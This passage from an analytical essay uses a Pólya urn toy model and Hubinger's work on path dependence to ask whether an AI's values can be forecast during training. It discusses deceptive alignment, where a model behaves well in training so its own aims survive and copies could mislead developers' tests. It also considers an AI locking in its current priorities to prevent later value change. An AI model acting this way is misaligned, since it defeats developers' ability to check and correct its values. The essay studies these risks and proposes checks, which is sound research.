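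The remaining case for predictability concerns training. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger contrasts high path dependence, where similar training processes can produce very different models, with low path dependence, where they all find essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on.

Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, as evidence for high path dependence. Some did equally well on new tasks, and others did very differently. As evidence for low path dependence, he cites networks that learn arithmetic. They can spend a long time on solutions that don't generalise and then switch to exactly the right algorithm, which is called grokking. He also cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing random weights until some fit the data. The two methods found particular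 solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the path training takes matters little.

Hubinger said he leaned "a little bit" towards low path dependence but thought both possibilities were plausible. Other findings have not settled the question. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that a continuous path of good solutions can connect the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on different data can learn internal representations similar enough to be interchangeable. But two models can lie on the same path and represent the world in the same way while making different choices in cases that training never covered.

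Arithmetic is also a favourable example because it has one right answer, whereas a conflict between honesty and kindness may have many resolutions that earn the same reward. Even if every run did reach the same values, they might not be good ones. Hubinger argues in his talk that training would by default produce models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and he examines that possibility under both low and high path dependence.

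### An AI that sees lock-in coming

The AI in the toy model never considers how its decisions will affect its later values. A more capable AI might realise that an early choice will count as a precedent, and act differently as a result.

It could delay by marking its first 100 decisions as provisional and giving them no weight. Honesty would still have 80 per cent of the weight afterwards. Delay helps only if the AI learns something useful in the meantime, because otherwise it faces the same urn later. An AI could also decline to change itself at all. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) states such a conclusion in its title. An AI might hold back because it is uncertain whether an improved version would keep the same values. But where AIs compete, those that delay may lose work or resources to those that don't.

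Randomising can make the outcome either more or less predictable. Suppose the AI settles every conflict between honesty and kindness by tossing a weighted coin that gives honesty an 80 per cent chance, regardless of its earlier choices. Each choice is random, but the share of choices that favour honesty approaches 80 per cent in every run. If the AI instead holds a single lottery, with an 80 per cent chance of following honesty forever and a 20 per cent chance of following kindness forever, nobody, including the AI, can know the result beforehand without access to the lottery.

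An AI that cares about both values, and cares less about each further gain in one of them, would prefer the repeated coin. It would also prefer the coin to the urn, because the urn gives the same average share but adds a risk of ending far from it. An AI with foresight could therefore choose a fixed compromise that anyone who knew its starting weights could forecast.

Foresight could also lead the AI to lock in its present priorities at once. An AI that ranks honesty first may think it would be a mistake to start ranking kindness first, and act to prevent the change. MacAskill notes that people can reason this way too, since leaving their values open to change may seem reckless if a much worse ideology could replace them. The AI would then keep whichever value ranked first when it became able to lock in its priorities. Arthur thought foresight would usually hasten lock-in among buyers, and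 it would do so here too. The uncertainty would also move earlier, because a forecaster would need to know when the AI would gain this ability and what its priorities would be then.

### Three meanings of "no one could forecast"

Someone who says that nobody could forecast an AI's values may mean that the training recipe does not determine them. The urn supports this claim, because two runs with the same rules and starting weights can end far apart, but how far apart depends on the weights. With starting weights of 400 and 100, the rules and weights determine the result to within a few percentage points.

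The claim may instead be that a forecaster can give only probabilities. The urn also supports this, provided the forecaster knows the rules but not the individual draws. If kindness starts with a weight of 1 against 4, the best possible forecast before the first conflict is that it has a 6.25 per cent chance of ending up ahead.

A forecaster who doesn't know the rules has to estimate that chance from finished runs. Even if each run had a one in 16 chance of not leaving honesty ahead, ten independent runs would all leave it ahead about 52 per cent of the time. A developer who trained ten models and found them all honest could therefore still face a one in 16 chance that the next would not be.

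The urn model does not support the strongest claim, that even running copies of an AI would not reveal where its values will settle. A copy that starts from the same state and receives the same random numbers makes the same decisions, so anyone who can run it faster than the original can see the result in advance. Copies that receive fresh random numbers show only the probability of each outcome.

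The strongest claim is true only if something that nobody can copy influences the AI. The most obvious candidate is the outside world, since an assistant's decisions depend on what its users ask and in what order, and a forecaster cannot copy the users. Arthur's forecasters had the same trouble with events too small for their models to include. An AI could also make a forecast wrong by learning of it and doing something else, although the forecaster could prevent this by keeping the forecast secret. Both obstacles could arise even if the AI's decisions never became precedents.

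An outcome that no one can forecast before the first decision may become predictable soon afterwards. In the toy model, the best guess of the AI's final mix is its present mix, and the table shows how quickly that guess improves when the weights start at 4 and 1.

| Conflicts decided so far | Typical error in forecasting honesty's final share | Chance that the present leader will not be the final one |
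|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3 points | 6.3% |
| 20 | 7.3 points | 3.9% |
| 95 | 3.7 points | 2.0% |
| 495 | 1.6 points | 0.9% |

These figures are averages over all runs, and a particular run can change the forecast much more. If kindness wins 12 of the first 20 conflicts, its chance of ending up ahead rises from about 6 to 58 per cent.

Developers can test whether an AI's values have settled without knowing the feedback rule. They could pause training partway through, make 100 copies of the AI, and continue training each one with different random numbers. If the copies ended up with very different values, the outcome was still open at the pause. If they ended up with similar values, the outcome had probably been decided by then, at least for the kinds of experience the copies went through. The earlier developers find that a run is going wrong, the smaller the intervention they need to change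 it.

Early checks are more useful for some training processes than for others. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, separate two questions that people often merge: how much finished models differ between runs, and how well a model's state midway through training predicts its final state. They leave open how the two are related. In Pólya's urn, runs differ greatly, but the midway state predicts the final state well. The arithmetic networks finish alike, but their midway state is a poor predictor because the final algorithm replaces what came before. For these networks, a forecaster learns more from another finished run than from inspecting the current one midway.

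Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that something similar could happen to values. A more general and efficient mechanism might develop late in training and erase much of what the model had learned earlier, including any safe behaviour that had looked stable. A forecast made from the early decisions would then be wrong, even if it had been improving steadily.

It would also be wrong if the early decisions did not reflect the AI's values. In what Hubinger calls deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training so that its own aims survive training. A hundred copies of such a model could agree in every test and still mislead the developers, because each copy would have the same reason to pretend.
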